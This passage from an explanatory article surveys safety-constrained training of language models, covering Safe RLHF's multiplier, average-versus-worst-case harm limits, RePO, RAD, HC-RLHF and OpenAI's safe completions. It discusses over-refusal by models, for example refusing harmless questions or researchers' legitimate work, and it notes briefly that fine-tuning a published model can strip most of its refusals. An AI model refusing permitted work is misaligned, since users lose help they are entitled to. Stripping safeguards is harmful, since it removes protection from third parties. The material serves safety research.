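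The method nonetheless worked well. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new prompts. The share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful than the original.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values between 0.01 and 100 in place of $\lambda$. The extreme values improved one objective but worsened the other, and the moderate ones (1 and 2) still did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed value equal to the final $\lambda$ has the same best policy, so Safe RLHF's advantage may come from the path training took or from gaps between the values tested. In later work, *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two algorithms that adjust the multiplier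 during training converge, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty.

### What an average limit lets through

A model can meet a limit on average harm by being extremely harmless on some prompts and harmful on others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model's replies to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0, but the second reply is harmful.

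*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a limit on average harm can allow some severely harmful replies even when harm scores can't go below zero. For instance, an average of at most 0.1 allows harm above 10 in almost 1% of replies, but no more than that. If scores can be negative, even this bound disappears, because very harmless replies can offset any number of harmful ones.

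Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, counts every negative cost as 0, so harmless replies train the model only for helpfulness. The penalty on harmful replies keeps rising, up to a ceiling, as long as any occur.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Harmless replies | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
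| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost far below a limit of 0, yet nearly a quarter of its replies are harmful. Both figures come from the cost model used in its training. GPT-4 judged replies to a mostly different set of prompts and rated a much smaller share as safe, 68.6% for the RePO Llama model and 45.9% for the Safe RLHF model.

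### Limits on the worst cases

Other successors to Safe RLHF try to make the limit more reliable or apply it to something other than the average.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a model under a deliberately strict limit on harmfulness, then estimates the model's average harmfulness score on prompts kept out of training. It releases the model only if this estimate gives, for example, 90% confidence that the true average meets the limit. In 30 trials, HC-RLHF never released a model that broke the limit. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, just under the 10% that the method allows. More importantly, the test only checks the average, so a model can pass it while giving some very harmful replies.

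*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with the reference model's. Its method, RAD, lets the developer choose how much each part of the distribution counts. One version counts only the worst replies, using *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the average over the worst share of outcomes. If 95 replies each have a cost of −3 and five each have a cost of 20, the average cost is −1.85, but the CVaR for the worst 5% is 20.

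On BeaverTails prompts, the CVaR version of RAD gave harmless replies 97% of the time, against 93% for Safe RLHF. Its worst replies were less harmful, but its average harm score was higher and its replies were less helpful. Other versions of RAD gave harmless replies 88% to 96% of the time, so the choice of weighting matters. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's reply less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

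Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit how often safety gets worse. Before fine-tuning a model on a new task, they record how probable it finds each of 5,000 safe replies. Fine-tuning may then make no more than 5% of these replies noticeably less likely. Whenever a training step would break this limit, the method makes the smallest correction that prevents it. They tested it on data in which half the examples were harmful answers. These are the results when the other half were school maths problems:

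| Model | Harmful replies before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After limited fine-tuning | Maths accuracy, ordinary | Maths accuracy, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The method kept harm close to its starting level, though it greatly reduced the smallest model's accuracy. But a limit set relative to the starting model still allows that model's level of harm, and the Llama model already gave harmful replies to 79% of the test prompts.

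Two other approaches aim for stronger guarantees. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training, including the experimental variants used to collect feedback, to meet the limits with high probability. In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), Ji, Ramesh and colleagues aim for safe replies with a probability approaching 1, without retraining the model.

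For a hospital summary, the most useful limit would be on invented facts. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) presents a method that limits how often these occur among the answers a system accepts, and detects inputs for which no answer can meet the limit. The experiments used factual questions, not documents. A summariser built this way would either give a summary that met the limit or notify the clinician that it couldn't.

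All these limits depend on measuring harm accurately. In the last two rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model misjudged whether a response was safe about one time in seven. That error rate is too high to confirm that a language model gives harmful replies only once in a thousand.

### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI trained its o3 model to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. This made its behaviour brittle. When a user asked for technical details about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge at a distance, o3 answered in full, but it refused a blunter request for the same details.

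*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. One reward model scores how well a reply follows the safety policy ($s$) and another scores how helpful it is ($h$), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product, $h\times s$. A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

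A reply with a severe violation has $s=0$, so it gets no reward however helpful it is, which works like a minimum requirement. For milder violations, helpfulness can still make up for lower safety. A fully helpful reply with a safety score of 0.6 gets 0.6, while a fully safe reply that is half as helpful gets 0.5. The product also favours compromises that a weighted sum can miss. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the full answer and the refusal both get 0, as does a coin flip between them, but the guarded answer gets $0.45\times0.45=0.20$.

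To test the method, human reviewers compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Model | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training apart from safety | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 (refusals) | 85% | 32% |
| | GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The first comparison is fairer, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. It shows a large gain in helpfulness with no overall loss of safety, although safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests in OpenAI's automated grading. Unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

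In the automated grading, helpfulness on malicious prompts also rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2.

OpenAI combines this graded reward with some firm rules. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even to give general information that the policy would otherwise allow. Anthropic seems to have balanced safety and helpfulness less explicitly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Yuan and colleagues, its system card reports a preference for responses that comply with policy and are more helpful, but gives no formula for combining the two.

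### What weights do better

The strictest kind of minimum requirement is a ranking in which any gain in safety outweighs any gain in helpfulness. A model that followed it would refuse to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife, since a refusal is very slightly safer. Weights handle trivial risks better because a small gain in helpfulness can outweigh a tiny risk.

A limit avoids needless refusals by ignoring any harm below it, but it can treat nearly identical harm scores very differently. With a limit of 1, a reply with a harm score of 0.99 beats a harmless reply that is slightly less helpful, while a reply that scores 1.01 is rejected. It would make more sense to set a limit for severe harm and a weight for any harm below that limit.

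*Safety as a Budget* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, adds a second limit to prevent over-refusal. The first limit caps the average probability of giving real help with harmful requests, and the second caps the average probability of refusing harmless ones. Each limit has its own multiplier. The scorer judges only what the reply does, because models asked to judge whether a prompt is harmful flag too many harmless prompts.

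But limits can be impossible to meet. In the Safe RLHF example where half the answers were full ones before training, putting all the weight on safety still leaves 0.7% of answers full, with an average cost of −1.97. If the developer set the limit at −2, $\lambda$ would keep growing until helpfulness no longer affected training. Two limits can also be incompatible. In the earlier bell-curve example, no threshold keeps the weaker model's over-refusal and harmful compliance both below 15.9%. A weighted sum always gives a solution, though not necessarily an acceptable one.

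Choosing a limit is also a value judgement. Dai and colleagues set theirs by hand, at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, and the cost model's zero point depends on what crowdworkers considered harmful. Every limit that affects training implies a weight, $\lambda$, which developers should check. If $\lambda$ were 50, training would sacrifice up to 50 points of helpfulness to avoid one point of harm, and the developer might decide that the limit was too strict.

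The right limit also depends on how the model is used. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues suggest that a medical service may need to allow almost no harmful output, while more risk is acceptable in a general assistant.

### Who should set the weight on safety?

This question matters in practice for steerable models because anyone who can write MAESTRO's prompt can ask for 100% helpfulness. Some users have good reasons to want less caution, such as the researchers whose interviews with survivors of violence triggered refusals. But a model usually can't verify who is asking or why.

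It seems more useful to ask who would bear the harm. A climber who wants frank advice about a dangerous route is accepting a risk to themselves, so they should have a lot of control. Someone who asks how to poison a neighbour should have none, because they can't accept the risk on the neighbour's behalf.

The harm categories in BeaverTails range from adult content to terrorism, and lowering a single safety weight relaxes the limits on all of them. A court clerk who summarises rape cases needs a model that will describe sexual violence accurately, but doesn't need one that will help with weapons. A separate setting for each category would solve this, and OpenAI's training already uses a separate written policy for each one.

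The organisation that deploys a model is often better placed than the user to change these settings. A court or hospital knows who its staff are and can take responsibility for how they use the model. A sensible arrangement would be for the developer to fix limits on severe harm to others, the deploying organisation to adjust the settings within those limits, and the user to choose the remaining balance. Anyone could ask for more safety. For weights $w$ chosen by the user, training would then aim for

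$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[w\cdot r(x,y)\right]\quad\text{with}\quad\Pr(\text{severe harm}\mid w)\le\alpha\ \text{ for every allowed }w,$$

where $\alpha$ is now the highest acceptable probability of severe harm.

The limit has to hold for every allowed $w$ separately. If it applied only to the average across all settings, safe replies at cautious settings could offset dangerous replies at permissive ones. To be 95% confident that severe harm occurs in fewer than one reply in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 replies without a single failure at each setting, or about 33,000 for a slider with 11 positions. The replies also need to be checked by something more reliable than the cost models described above.

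*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, so an organisation could use different limits for different services without retraining. But whoever runs the model also controls the limit, so a developer that publishes a model's parameters can't enforce one. Users can also fine-tune a published model, which Guo and colleagues found can remove most of its refusals.
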